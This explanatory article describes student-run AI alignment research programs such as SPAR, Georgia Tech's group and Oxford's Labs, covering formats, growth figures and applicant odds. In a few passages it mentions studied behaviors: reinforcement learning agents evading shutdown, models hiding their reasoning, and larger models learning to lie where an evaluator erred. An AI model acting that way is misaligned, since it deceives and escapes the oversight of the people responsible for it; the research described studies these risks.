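# Student-Organized AI Alignment Research Programs, Mentorships and Hackathons

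## What are student-organized alignment research programs?

Student-organized alignment research programs give university students, and other people new to research, a part-time project on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). University clubs devoted to AI safety run many of them and founded others. Participants work on a project for about a semester under an experienced researcher, join a weekend hackathon, or replicate a published experiment. The best-known program, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), took its present form at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It now belongs to Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university groups. Kairos expects more than 500 participants a round. Organizers hope to produce both research and new researchers, but a program can do well at one and badly at the other.

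AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model instead of writing rules for its behavior. Training adjusts a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, and a model can score well while doing something nobody wanted. Some alignment researchers look inside the network for the causes of such behavior (a field called interpretability), some design tests to expose dangerous behavior, and some try to change the training itself. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, a page for applicants, mentions past projects on detecting undesired behavior and on using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, to produce agents that people can shut down. It also mentions a survey of the economic risks of advanced AI, which is not alignment research in the strict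 sense. The programs also take projects in AI policy and security, and *SPAR Spring 2026*, a call for applicants, included biosecurity for the first time.

### From reading course to research project

A university AI safety group is a club run by undergraduate and graduate students, usually alongside a full course load. In April 2026 Georgia Tech described its group, the AI Safety Initiative, as a mixture of guest talks, reading and discussion groups, and independent projects, with a ten-member executive board. Most newcomers join through an introductory fellowship, which is a reading and discussion course of several weeks, not a paid position. MIT AI Alignment's fellowship takes two hours a week for eight weeks, requires no background in AI, and includes free food. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* lists a syllabus covering the direction of AI development, evidence that AI systems already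 misbehave, how misbehavior could cause harm, and technical approaches to preventing it.

A student who finishes an introductory AI safety course knows the main arguments but may never have run an experiment. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025) estimates that more than 90 percent of the Georgia Tech group's active members had taken its introductory course, but that fewer than 20 percent of those who took the course became active. That leaves a small group of committed students who have already done what the club offers beginners. At Georgia Tech, they could apply to the group's research programs after six weeks. The Berkeley organizers argued in 2023 that groups everywhere had a standard template for the introductory course but nothing comparable for technically strong students who wanted to go further. They added that many of the strongest students cared more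 about research than about the other activities that might introduce them to AI safety, so a research program would also recruit people whom a reading group would miss. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that the Harvard group's 35 members were already conducting research and hosting reading groups, and that roughly 50 other students were in its fellowship.

Organizers disagree about whether student clubs should run research projects. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide that collects the views of organizers from 13 groups, includes a poll on whether research projects are generally a good activity for people who have finished the introductory course. Seven organizers agreed and five disagreed, though twelve votes are too few to show what student groups in general think. Groups that had run their own research projects reported mixed success at most. Some organizers argued that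 a club without highly skilled graduate students has no special ability to teach basic research skills, and that universities often offer undergraduates better first research positions. The organizers largely agreed on sending members to outside AI safety research programs such as SPAR or the more selective MATS.

Outside programs have limited places. In a comment on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organizer from the University of Chicago's group said SPAR had become so competitive that an impressive first-year student with no research experience would probably not get in, and saw this as the gap for campus groups to fill. The Georgia Tech organizers replied that they rarely meet such students. They estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the new undergraduates who want to do research with them have had no exposure to technical research. They think these students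 lack a first published piece of AI safety work, which can greatly shorten the path to a full-time job. If their estimate holds at other universities, campus programs are useful more for steering people with some research experience toward AI safety than for offering a first taste of research.

### The three formats

In a mentored project, a participant or small team (the mentees) works for about a semester on a question that an experienced researcher (the mentor) has proposed. SPAR projects last three months, with an option to extend. Mentors supervise for two to ten hours a week, and mentees work five to twenty. Over a thirteen-week round, each mentee works about 65 to 260 hours, so a three-month project may amount to less than two weeks of full-time work. The expected output is a finished piece of research, such as a paper or report, that someone outside the team can read and judge. Organizers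 also ask for writing along the way. In early 2025, SPAR required a midterm report and a final report, with an optional poster session.

A hackathon, or research sprint, compresses the work into one to three days. *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, a call for a 2024 event by the organization Apart Research, describes the usual format, in which teams of one to five people spend a weekend producing a PDF report and a jury awards prizes. Esben Kran of Apart Research explained the choice of length in a comment on Hao's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, an account of a campus event at Georgia Tech. He wrote that the one-day events he had helped run never worked well except for brainstorming, because teams often have no working code or settled idea until the second morning. He said events longer than a weekend put people off because participants with free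 weekdays have an advantage in competing for prizes. He also found that participants given three weeks tend to spend less time on the project than those given two days. He gave no figures, but the Georgia Tech organizers said his observations matched their experience.

A weekend leaves little time to teach a team, so hackathon organizers provide most of their guidance beforehand. Kran recommended a report template, clear judging criteria, and starter code that participants could copy and run with two commands to produce a minimal submission. Teams are meant to produce an "original pilot research paper," a small first test of an idea. People used to software industry hackathons may expect to build a product instead. Many participants in AI Safety México's 2026 research hackathon arrived intending to ship one, and the organizers were glad to have discovered this on the first day.

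The third format is replication, in which participants repeat a published experiment to learn the method, check the result, or both. These projects vary in length. University courses unrelated to alignment use the format widely. In *517 Project Guidelines*, written for a course on language processing, teams of three try to reproduce the experiments in a recent conference paper, both to learn about current research and to contribute something useful to it. *Group Research Project*, from another course, gives teams of three to five students a list of papers whose experiments can run on a laptop and about 40 days to write and present a scientific report. In alignment, Reed's *Replicating Toy Models of Universality* describes a replication done alone as the four-week project of an introductory course in 2024. The original paper examined whether different neural networks learn the same solution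 to the same mathematical task. Reed had the time and skill to repeat only two of its analyses, on networks trained on a single task, and judged that this was enough to confirm the paper's main claim.

The easiest way to replicate a paper is to rerun its original code. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a full-time replication team, proposes a stricter procedure in which researchers build the experiment from scratch exactly as the paper describes it, compare the results, and then look for anything odd. A beginner can start a replication with less supervision than an original project, because the paper already provides the question, the method and an answer to compare with. But if the results differ, the error may be in the paper or in the student's own code, and a beginner may struggle to tell which. A replication intended to check a result therefore needs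 help from an experienced researcher near the end, even if it did not need it at the start.

### Who does what

Organizers handle the logistics, including finding mentors, advertising, processing applications, arranging money for computing and tracking deadlines. The mentor chooses the project and who works on it. At SPAR, a mentor writes the proposal, decides what to ask applicants, and may accept as many as seem promising, or none. Participants do most of the reading, coding, experimenting and writing.

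Mentees and mentors can each be students or professionals. SPAR accepts mentees from undergraduates to people in mid-career, and many have no research experience. It looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has been through MATS, and accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional circumstances. Some mentors are therefore students, and on its early-2025 site SPAR invited junior mentors to treat the program as a trial of their own ability to lead research. Campus groups sometimes split the mentor's job. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes an arrangement in which faculty members are the mentors and experienced student organizers help run the projects as research managers.

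People often call these programs "student-run," which can mean that students organize the program, do the research, or direct the research by choosing the question and deciding how to pursue it. When SPAR was a joint effort of the groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, students organized it and did the research, but advisors proposed the projects. Kairos has since taken over, so students no longer organize it, though many still do the research. In a course that assigns replications, teachers organize the work and students do it. A hackathon team comes closest to student-directed research, since it picks its own idea within the organizers' theme.

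The Georgia Tech group shows how loosely the label "student-organized" fits. Georgia Tech calls the group "entirely student-run," with a few faculty advisors, which describes who governs it. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student and member, recruits undergraduates from the group for his own projects, so the student directing that research has years more training than the people he recruits. This difference affects how to assign credit when judging the programs. A good paper from a mentored project is weak evidence of what undergraduates can do by themselves, because it may owe its central idea to the mentor. When a team chooses its own question, a poor report may reflect a bad choice that a mentor would have caught early.

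### Three claimed benefits

In 2023, the Berkeley organizers gave three reasons for having students do research, each of which needs different evidence to evaluate. The projects could produce research results, and participants would gain experience. The projects would also provide evidence of who was suited to alignment research. Participants could find out whether they liked the work, and others could use their performance to decide whom to take on next.

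A research result is a finding, dataset, tool or argument that other researchers can use. The test is whether the claim survived checking and whether anyone built on it, regardless of what the participants learned. A program deserves credit only for its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so what the mentor would otherwise have done with the time also matters. If a mentor spends more hours explaining an experiment than it would have taken to run it alone, the project may produce a sound paper and still reduce the total research done in the field.

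To judge how well a program gives participants experience, an evaluator would want to know what they could do at the end that they could not do at the start, and whether similar applicants who missed out on a place learned as much elsewhere in the same months. Good papers can be misleading evidence of learning, because strong participants already have skills when they arrive. In the 2023 Berkeley round, most projects called for solid experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning, and the applicants mentors accepted tended to have done machine learning research before.

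Screening means using a project to judge who is likely to do good research later. Testing whether those judgments are accurate requires following the participants who did badly as well as those who did well. A program could screen well while teaching nothing, as an entrance exam can. It could also screen badly even if every project succeeded, since there is little basis for telling participants apart when all the teams turn in respectable work. Individual results are also noisy, because a weak result may come from an unlucky choice of question and a strong one from a capable teammate. Participants also screen themselves, which makes a program's success harder to measure. SPAR tells applicants that they can learn "whether this path is right for you." Someone who learns that it is not and leaves has gotten what the program promised, but would be counted as a loss in a tally of alumni working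 in AI safety.

A project can therefore train its members well even if the research fails. A team that spends a semester on an idea that turns out to be wrong may produce nothing others can use, but its members may still have learned how to design a control, find a bug and abandon a hypothesis. If a mentor instead rescues a struggling project by writing the crucial code, the paper may be good, but the mentees will have learned less than their authorship suggests, and a future employer who reads it will overestimate them.

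The choice of benefit also affects whom a program should admit. In the discussion under *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the Chicago organizer said that a first research experience for very junior students was among the most valuable things the group provided, even though those students were probably three or more years from a research job. The Georgia Tech organizers agreed that a first experience matters but wanted to reserve it for the best people and place them in highly competent teams. An organizer who mainly wants to train people has reason to admit the beginners who will improve most, while one who mainly wants results has reason to admit the applicants who need the least help.

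## How did SPAR grow, and how does a project work?

SPAR has always let each mentor decide whom to admit. The Berkeley organizers made that rule in spring 2023, when they had 12 mentors and about a month to prepare. Kairos has kept it while the program has grown from 38 participants to more than 300 in a round.

### From Stanford and Oxford to Berkeley

SPAR takes its name from the Supervised Program in Alignment Research that Stanford AI Alignment ran before Berkeley started its own. Gabriel Mukobi founded the Stanford group while he was a student there. In their account of the first Berkeley round, SPAR (2023), the organizers thanked Mukobi and Aaron Scher for materials they "drew heavily from, not least the program name."

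The Berkeley organizers also took inspiration from Oxford, where students had started an AI safety group in January 2022 and were running supervised projects called Labs. The founders reported in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group* that a Labs project took only about one hour a week of an expert supervisor's time, which they thought made the format especially valuable if the field was short of mentors. They gave no count of projects or results in the post and later added a note that they no longer endorsed everything in it, so it is better evidence of what Berkeley borrowed than of how well Labs worked.

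An hour of expert time a week can be enough if someone else handles the daily management. The Oxford organizers did some of this by actively helping to assign tasks. The Berkeley organizers left management to the mentors, which gave them little to do in the middle of the semester but also less chance to notice a project going off track.

Many university groups had already tried small research programs, and they generally reported having too few organizers and mentors. The Berkeley organizers thought a program shared among universities could ease both shortages. One team would handle the administration for everyone, and a researcher with a project ready could advertise it once to students at many universities. A larger pool of applicants would also let mentors be more selective. MATS (then called SERI MATS) relied mostly on well-established researchers to lead its projects. The Berkeley organizers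 proposed to accept graduate students and MATS participants as mentors too, which gave them many more potential mentors.

### The first Berkeley round

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) contacted researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area a few weeks before the semester, and 12 submitted proposals. Their organizations included the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research nonprofits FAR AI and Redwood Research, and the AI company Anthropic. SPAR (2023) lists 11 projects, one with two supervisors. Four of the 12 supervisors gave the training program MATS as an affiliation.

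Most of the projects were technical. For example, Marius Hobbhahn offered one on detecting hidden behavior in small models, and Leon Lang offered one on reinforcement learning agents that evade shutdown. Erik Jenner proposed a literature review. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered open-source software work to help students develop the skills of a research engineer.

Berkeley students had about a week to apply, which is normal for the university's technology clubs. People in the wider AI safety community could apply through a separate form with the same deadline, January 25. Mentors saw the Berkeley applications first. They accepted 17 of the 34 Berkeley applicants (50 percent) and 21 of the 62 outside applicants (34 percent). The head start may explain some of the gap, and the organizers planned to drop it in later rounds. Outsiders still made up more than half of the 38 participants.

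Participants from Berkeley could earn research credit through BASIS's faculty advisor, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Anyone who had not studied AI safety in reasonable depth had to take the group's student-led course alongside the project. BASIS had started its reading group only the previous autumn and did not want to limit the program to people who already knew the subject. It also held a weekend retreat with Stanford AI Alignment, where researchers gave talks and answered questions, and ended the semester with project presentations.

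The organizers then published a list of what had gone wrong. One of them had expected three to five projects, and the team had begun preparing only about a month before the semester, which left little time to advertise. At another computer science club's social event, an organizer met students who thought the program was "neat" but had already committed their time elsewhere. The organizers had not planned each step of the application process and spent many hours on emails between applicants and mentors. One organizer ended up with most of the work, partly because the team failed to delegate it.

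BASIS did not apply for funding, because time was short and similar student programs had failed to get any, so it could not immediately repay participants for the computing they used. The organizers also knew little about how projects were going once they were under way, and wanted to stay better informed so that they could help teams correct course. Starting earlier would fix the rushed advertising, but the other problems were harder for student volunteers to solve because they required a budget and someone with time to run the program.

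### Three campuses, then Kairos

The Georgia Tech and Stanford groups joined Berkeley in running the autumn 2023 round. Gaurav Sett invited undergraduates and junior graduate students to take part, with senior graduate students, faculty and professionals as advisors. The organizers took applications in two waves. The first produced 18 projects, more than the entire earlier Berkeley round, and most were in alignment research. Sett asked for more governance and engineering projects in the second.

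SPAR's timetable for early 2024 had two waves, one intended for universities with semesters, such as Berkeley and Georgia Tech, and the other for those with quarters, such as Stanford. The dates were only a guide, because organizers reviewed proposals and applications as they arrived.

In *For Mentors*, SPAR's autumn 2023 organizers asked mentors for at least one hour a week, about what Oxford's supervisors gave. A mentor could direct the work closely or act as a consultant while the students managed the project themselves. The organizers saw their main contribution as gathering proposals and applications in one place. By spring 2025, SPAR expected most mentors to give at least two hours a week.

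SPAR had also opened to professionals before it changed hands. SPAR (2024) invited "students and professionals" to take part in a virtual summer round scheduled for June 14 to September 10, 2024.

Kairos announced its launch in October 2024. It took over SPAR, then on its fifth iteration, and a separate program that paired organizers of university AI safety groups with mentors. Its first SPAR round was in spring 2025, according to *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024). Kairos could also pay for computing, which the Berkeley students had struggled to do.

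In 2025, Kairos was advertising for its third employee while SPAR served more than 150 people with more than 40 mentors. Kairos still had only three staff in January 2026, and they also ran support for university groups. So few staff can manage hundreds of participants because the mentors do nearly all the work of choosing and supervising them. Kairos sought out programs like this, in which each additional participant costs little.

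### How large is it now?

SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and, according to SPAR (2025), had more than 160 participants. For autumn 2025, SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 mentees. The final number of mentees was 309, in 55 countries, according to Kairos. The spring 2026 list on SPAR's website had 137 projects. For the autumn 2026 round, Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

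| Round | Organizer | Projects | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Berkeley group | 11 listed | 96 people | 38 |
| Autumn 2023 | Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford groups | 18 in the first wave | – | – |
| Spring 2025 (February 10 to May 17) | Kairos | 46 | – | more than 160 |
| Autumn 2025 (September 15 to December 20) | Kairos | 80 | – | 309 |
| Spring 2026 (February 16 to May 16) | Kairos | 137 listed | 2,400 | – |
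| Autumn 2026 | Kairos | – | 6,000 | well over 500 expected |

These counts are approximate. SPAR advertised more than 90 projects at the closing event of the autumn 2025 round, but Kairos counted 80. Kairos says SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took over. Growth from 160 participants to a little over 500 is closer to threefold, so Kairos is probably measuring from an earlier, smaller round.

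The average team has stayed about the same size, with 3.5 participants per listed project in spring 2023, about 3.5 in spring 2025 and 3.9 in autumn 2025. SPAR has therefore grown by finding more mentors. It says in *SPAR Spring 2026* that it increased the number of projects by about 50 percent in one round without changing its standard for accepting them. At 2025 team sizes, the 137 projects listed for spring 2026 would have taken roughly 480 to 530 mentees, or fewer if some mentors cancelled.

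SPAR has also broadened its subject matter. The spring 2026 call had about 58 projects in alignment, evaluations and control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), 18 in interpretability, 45 in policy and governance, and 21 in security. Smaller numbers were in biosecurity, the philosophy of AI and the welfare of AI systems. Because some projects are in more than one category, the first two categories together make up at most a little over half of the list.

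Kairos does not define "application," and one person can apply to several projects, so the 6,000 could be people or forms. The autumn 2025 figures suggest that people are more likely. In that round SPAR accepted 13 percent of those who applied to one or two projects, and larger shares of those who applied to more. At a rate of 13 percent, filling 309 places takes about 2,380 applicants, who send at least one form each. At the higher rates it takes fewer applicants, but each sends at least three forms, so the total number of forms is higher. Autumn 2025 must therefore have generated at least about 2,400 forms, and probably several thousand.

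Kairos is almost certainly comparing against the spring 2026 round, since it had said that round would probably be the only one until the autumn. If the round's 2,400 applications were counted by form, interest in SPAR stayed flat or fell while the number of projects rose by half or more. If they were counted by person, around one in five applicants got a place, which fits the autumn 2025 acceptance rates. This reasoning depends on nearly all 309 mentees having come through the ordinary application process.

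On this reading, 500 to 600 places in autumn 2026 would mean accepting 8 to 10 percent of applicants, about half the spring rate. The first Berkeley round accepted 40 percent. Competition has probably not increased quite that much, because Kairos says many more of the new applications seem to be of lower quality, while the number of good ones has grown more slowly. The figure of well over 500 places is a forecast, and Kairos's forecast for autumn 2025 was about a third too low.

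### A project from proposal to continuation

A SPAR project begins with a mentor's proposal. Mentors for spring 2026 could apply from early November, more than three months before the research began. They had to describe work that fit the program's length and part-time hours, and explain how it would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. SPAR (2025) also invited biosecurity proposals, which had to offer some help against biological attacks that AI makes easier but did not have to be about AI. SPAR generally rules out laboratory work because the program is remote.

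Some proposals leave far more to the mentees than others. Wen Xing of MATS wanted to know whether a model that conceals its reasoning is being deceptive or just following instructions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a human or another program can check it for signs of trouble, but a model can leave things out. In Xing's design, mentees give a model the same instruction to hide something, once with harmless content and once with harmful content. If the model complies less only when the content is harmful, its ability to follow instructions doesn't fully explain its behavior. Xing had already chosen the question, the main comparison and how to read the result. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, by contrast, offered data from four editions of a survey on AI progress and asked mentees to find patterns in it and publish them.

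SPAR checks mentors as well as projects, according to its page for mentees. Senior graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, faculty and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within SPAR's subject areas, whereas junior graduate students and MATS participants have to stay close to their existing research. Mentors do not need supervising experience, and SPAR (2025) promised guidance to those who lack it. SPAR thus selects mentors mainly for their research, so some may still be learning to supervise.

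After approving a project, SPAR advertises it and collects applications. Prospective mentees for spring 2026 could apply from December 17 to January 14, answering general questions and questions written by each mentor. Under an earlier procedure, SPAR staff sent each mentor an online table of applicants soon after applications opened, and the mentor could start interviewing immediately. Because many mentors do not wait for the deadline, SPAR advises people to apply early. A mentor who accepts nobody can cancel the project. Kairos said in 2026 that a surge in applicants had led it to automate much of the screening across its programs, but it did not say how much of SPAR's screening was automated.

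Research for the spring 2026 round started on February 16. The earlier guidelines asked mentors to meet the whole team every week and each mentee every week or two, and to track everyone's tasks. They set no limit on team size, but warned mentors against taking on more people than they could supervise properly. For a mentor with four mentees, a one-hour team meeting each week and a half-hour meeting with each person every other week add up to two hours a week, the minimum SPAR expects of a mentor. Reading drafts or checking code would take extra time.

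Judging by its published terms, SPAR has never paid its mentors. Under the earlier guidelines, neither mentors nor mentees received pay, and *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* still listed mentoring as volunteer work for autumn 2026. Projects can get money for expenses, however. In spring 2026, they could apply for grants of up to $30,000 for costs such as computing and access to commercial models.

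SPAR wanted the midterm and final reports of early 2025 to give others something to read. The spring 2026 terms required regular written reports to keep mentees making steady progress. Such reports also give SPAR's staff some view of how projects are going, which partly addresses the Berkeley organizers' complaint that they could not tell which projects were in trouble. But a midterm report in a thirteen-week round arrives after six or seven weeks, when a team that chose a bad approach at the start has already used half its time. Kairos evidently thinks projects need closer support, since it plans to hire research managers for less experienced mentors.

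Near the end of the round, the teams present their work at Demo Day, an online conference with posters and short talks. The May 2025 event was open to the public, lasted four and a half hours, and included a career fair with organizations such as MATS and METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models. It took place six days before the official end of the spring round, so some teams may have been presenting unfinished work. SPAR has awarded prizes for the best posters and talks, totaling $7,000 in one year.

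SPAR says many mentors and mentees keep working together after the three months, but it gives no number. Some mentors continue a line of work with new mentees. For example, a spring 2026 project on AI agents' awareness of their own situation followed an earlier project by the same mentors.

### What are an applicant's chances?

In autumn 2025, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two SPAR projects got a place, compared with 20 percent of those who applied to three to five and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. SPAR says each mentor judges an application separately, so it advises people to apply to as many projects as they have the time and energy for.

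The chance per application seems to fall, though, as people send more. Suppose that each application has the same probability of success, *p*, and that the outcomes are independent. Someone who sends *n* applications fails at all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of getting at least one place, *P*, is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Rearranging this gives the chance per application:

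*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

SPAR reports ranges instead of exact numbers of applications, so the table below uses the middle of each range.

| Applications sent | Value used for *n* | Share who got a place | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 13% | 8.9% |
| 3–5 | 4 | 20% | 5.4% |
| 6–10 | 8 | 33% | 4.9% |

If people who sent eight applications had an independent 9 percent chance with each, a little over half of them would have got in somewhere, but only a third did. They may have spent less time on each application, or added less suitable projects after applying to the best matches. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an applicant whom one mentor finds too inexperienced will probably seem so to others. This makes extra applications less useful than the formula implies.

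The size of the drop depends on using the middle of each range. If everyone in the lowest group applied to two projects and everyone in the highest to six, the chance per application would be 6.7 percent for the lowest group and 6.5 percent for the highest, almost no drop. A fall from about 9 percent to about 5 percent is a reasonable estimate, but confirming it would require exact numbers from SPAR.

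The figures also don't prove that sending more applications raised anyone's chances from 13 to 33 percent. People who apply to eight projects may be more committed than people who apply to one, or have skills that fit more of the projects. For example, strong applicants might have a 40 percent chance of getting in and weak ones 10 percent, however many applications they send. If strong applicants made up 10 percent of the group that applied to the fewest projects, a third of the middle group and 77 percent of the group that applied to the most, the acceptance rates would match those SPAR reported.

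That example is deliberately extreme. SPAR's advice is probably right for most people, because an extra application to a project that fits will sometimes succeed where the others fail, and it is unlikely to hurt as long as it doesn't make the others worse. But SPAR cannot say how much applicants would gain without comparing similar people who sent different numbers of applications.

An applicant's choice of projects may matter more than the number they apply to. The most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. If each had taken four people, about the average, the first would have accepted 1.6 percent of its applicants and the second 80 percent. The real gap may have been smaller, since a mentor with five applicants may find that none has the right skills. SPAR marks projects with fewer applications on its website, but warns that their places can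 fill up quickly once the label attracts attention. Mentors often want specific skills, such as economics or a particular programming language, and SPAR suggests searching the project list for skills one already has. An able applicant can fail by choosing projects poorly, so a rejection from SPAR is weak evidence about someone's research ability.

### Is SPAR still a student program?

Students no longer run SPAR, and its mentees include both students and people who finished university years ago. By the time Kairos announced its 2026 plans, it had 12 staff, a new lead for SPAR and a $50 million grant for its work as a whole. SPAR's calls for applicants do not include the proportion of mentees who are students, so it is unclear whether students are still the majority.

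The change in who may lead a project is clearer. In autumn 2023, the student organizers would consider a proposal from anyone who was evidently qualified to carry it out. SPAR's current requirements for mentors exclude nearly all undergraduates. Graduate students can still qualify, so some research is still student-led, but an undergraduate who joins SPAR will almost always work on someone else's research question.

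The change lets students work with mentors from Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute, whom few campus clubs could recruit. But a remote program with mentees in 55 countries cannot arrange course credit through one friendly professor or send all its beginners to the same class, as the Berkeley group did. Kairos supports student organizers through a separate program, the Pathfinder Fellowship, which had 65 fellows at 51 universities in autumn 2025. Undergraduates who want to organize research or choose its questions will usually have more opportunity to do so in one of those campus groups.

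## How do research programs run by a single campus group differ?

A campus group can bring its students together in person every week, which SPAR cannot, but it usually has few AI safety researchers nearby to lead projects. The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech has tried several ways around this shortage, and its organizers have published figures for most of them, including the ones they gave up.

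### From fellowship to research at Georgia Tech

According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the group's introductory fellowship received more than 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, which met for ninety minutes a week. Fewer than a fifth of fellows stay on as active members, so those 96 to 128 participants would produce at most about 25 active members.

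The fellowship grew in 2025–26 and gained a policy version, as the organizers reported in the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026*.

| Round | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted fellows meeting in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% | 28 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% | 5 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | 50 |
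| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | 11 |

The organizers had too little capacity in the autumn and think they missed several great applicants. Undergraduates had the lowest acceptance rate for the technical version, at 27 percent, compared with 53 percent for master's students. This fits the organizers' announcement in 2025 that they would spend less time training new undergraduates. They reasoned that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. In the spring, when there were fewer applicants, the acceptance rate was 76 percent for both groups.

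The technical cohorts kept half their members to the end, while the policy cohorts kept 85 percent. Many fellows stopped doing the readings, so the organizers may move the reading into the sessions. They also plan to spend more time on why AI safety matters and less on individual technical papers. They want more in-person cohorts because engagement seems easier to maintain in person, but their figures give little support for this change. Most policy fellows (27 of 43) met online and most technical fellows (78 of 126) met in person, yet retention was much higher in the policy cohorts. The material may have mattered more than the meeting format, but testing this would require separate attendance figures for online and in-person cohorts.

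Fellows who finish have no obvious next step. Until 2025 only the most involved members, mostly organizers, did research, because no professor was actively interested in AI safety and SPAR filled up quickly. In April 2025 the organizers put out a call for researchers, and more than 30 students responded. Six projects ran over the summer, mentored by faculty and managed by students. The organizers have also tried mentoring projects themselves, supplying ideas and sorting people into teams. They expected only two of six such projects to produce something publishable, and those two took much longer than they had hoped. Participants and managers said they lacked the time. The organizers also blamed the way people joined, which made it easy for a student to say yes and slack off later.

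In another attempt, students had to do more at the start. Fellows read SPAR's list of projects, picked a few mentors, proposed follow-up ideas and worked on them for one or two weeks. The organizers offered to help them approach outside mentors, but none of the fellows pursued a project afterward. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is not sure this needs fixing, because anyone who contributes to AI safety will have to act without prompting at some point. Waiting for students to act on their own is a reasonable way to find those who already have initiative, but a beginner may not know how to continue alone after two weeks, and SPAR is most likely to turn away beginners.

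The group's engineering study groups also lost most of their members. They used materials from the AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a course in the technical skills needed for alignment research. Participants kept one another on schedule, and organizers helped those who asked. Eight people joined in the first months of 2025, most of them planning careers in AI safety research. About 40 people eventually took part, but only two still work with the group, and the organizers have closed the program. They concluded that a demanding curriculum needs more contact than they had provided. Some of the other 38 may have learned a lot and used it elsewhere, so the figure measures retention better than learning. The organizers now run workshops of two to three hours on single topics. They believe these need far fewer resources and are about as useful for motivated people, but they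 gave no figures for the comparison.

The organizers' main advice to other groups is to give promising individuals a lot of attention. The group's leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations with newcomers each week and pair each new organizer with an experienced one. They credit one-to-one meetings with several successes, including an organizer who is now chief of staff at METR. More than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs between the two accounts. Almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed an early interest in AI safety. The group may therefore be better at finding and supporting interested people than at changing anyone's mind.

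### Supplying a university lab

Glenn Matlin, the doctoral student who recruits undergraduates from the group, told Georgia Tech that he considers it "like a third lab." The group finds students who care about AI safety and teaches them the basics, and Matlin gives them a research project. As a fellow, he also put together research that helped him apply to MATS, which connected him to more funding. According to the organizers, he is now starting an organization to study how training data shapes the personas that language models adopt.

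This arrangement avoids two of the problems in the group's own projects. Matlin needs the work done for his research, so he has a reason to keep it moving, and he can choose students he has already met. But the supply of projects depends on doctoral students like him, who eventually leave Georgia Tech.

Professors stay on campus longer than students, but their research interests may be outside AI safety. Ishan Khire, a first-year student, went from one general meeting to the fellowship and then to a project with Giri Krishnan of the computing faculty on predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which is not alignment research in itself. A student who takes whatever faculty project is available may learn to do research without learning much about AI safety. The organizers are trying to bring more professors into the field. In 2025–26 they met about eight new ones, which led to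 several projects, including a collaboration with the interpretability company Goodfire. More than six faculty members have also verbally committed to a proposed AI safety research center, which could keep supervising students after the current organizers graduate.

### Supervision at Oxford and Cambridge

In Oxford's Labs program, student organizers and an expert shared the supervision. By summer 2023, an organization called AI Safety Hub was running a program also called Labs. The Oxford founders used an AI Safety Hub email address, so the later program probably grew out of theirs. AI Safety Hub's program lasted 12 weeks, part-time or full-time, and put 22 participants in five teams. A senior researcher supervised each team, AI Safety Hub managed the projects, and every team aimed to write a conference-style machine learning paper.

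One team worked with Francis Rhys Ward, who had already helped write a formal definition of deception in AI systems. His five participants turned part of it into tests of language models. They trained models using rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and found that larger models learned to lie specifically in the cases the evaluator got wrong. Because the theory already existed, the team did not have to spend its 12 weeks looking for a question. Four of the five teams eventually had papers accepted at workshops or conferences.

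AI Safety Hub said it could not afford to pay the 2023 participants. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended £37,359 for the program around that time. If the grant covered the 2023 round, it came to about £1,700 per participant before staff costs. The program then became LASR Labs, a full-time program in London. Its 13-week round in early 2026 offered a stipend of £11,000, and the next round runs from January to April 2027. Few students could combine a full-time program with a term's courses, so it is now largely separate from campus life.

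Oxford students still have an option that takes much less time. In 2025 OAISI, the university's AI safety group, held project evenings from 5 to 9 p.m. every Thursday in term and provided project ideas. Attending every week of an eight-week term would take 32 hours, about half the minimum for a SPAR project.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub pairs students with outside researchers through Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS). Teams spend an intensive first week together in person, then work remotely for two to three months. The hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026), sent to students at Purdue University in Indiana, advertised more than 20 projects, including one on AI control with James Lucassen of Redwood Research. The invitation listed Cambridge as the location of that summer's opening week, but a notice to Oxford mathematics students listed Oxford.

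If the opening week takes 40 hours, it accounts for almost 30 percent of a participant's time. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*, the page for the January to April 2025 round, asked for about eight hours a week, which comes to 96 hours over twelve weeks and 136 with the opening week. Mentors are expected to give the project about ten hours in the opening week, so the team can agree on a plan while the mentor is available.

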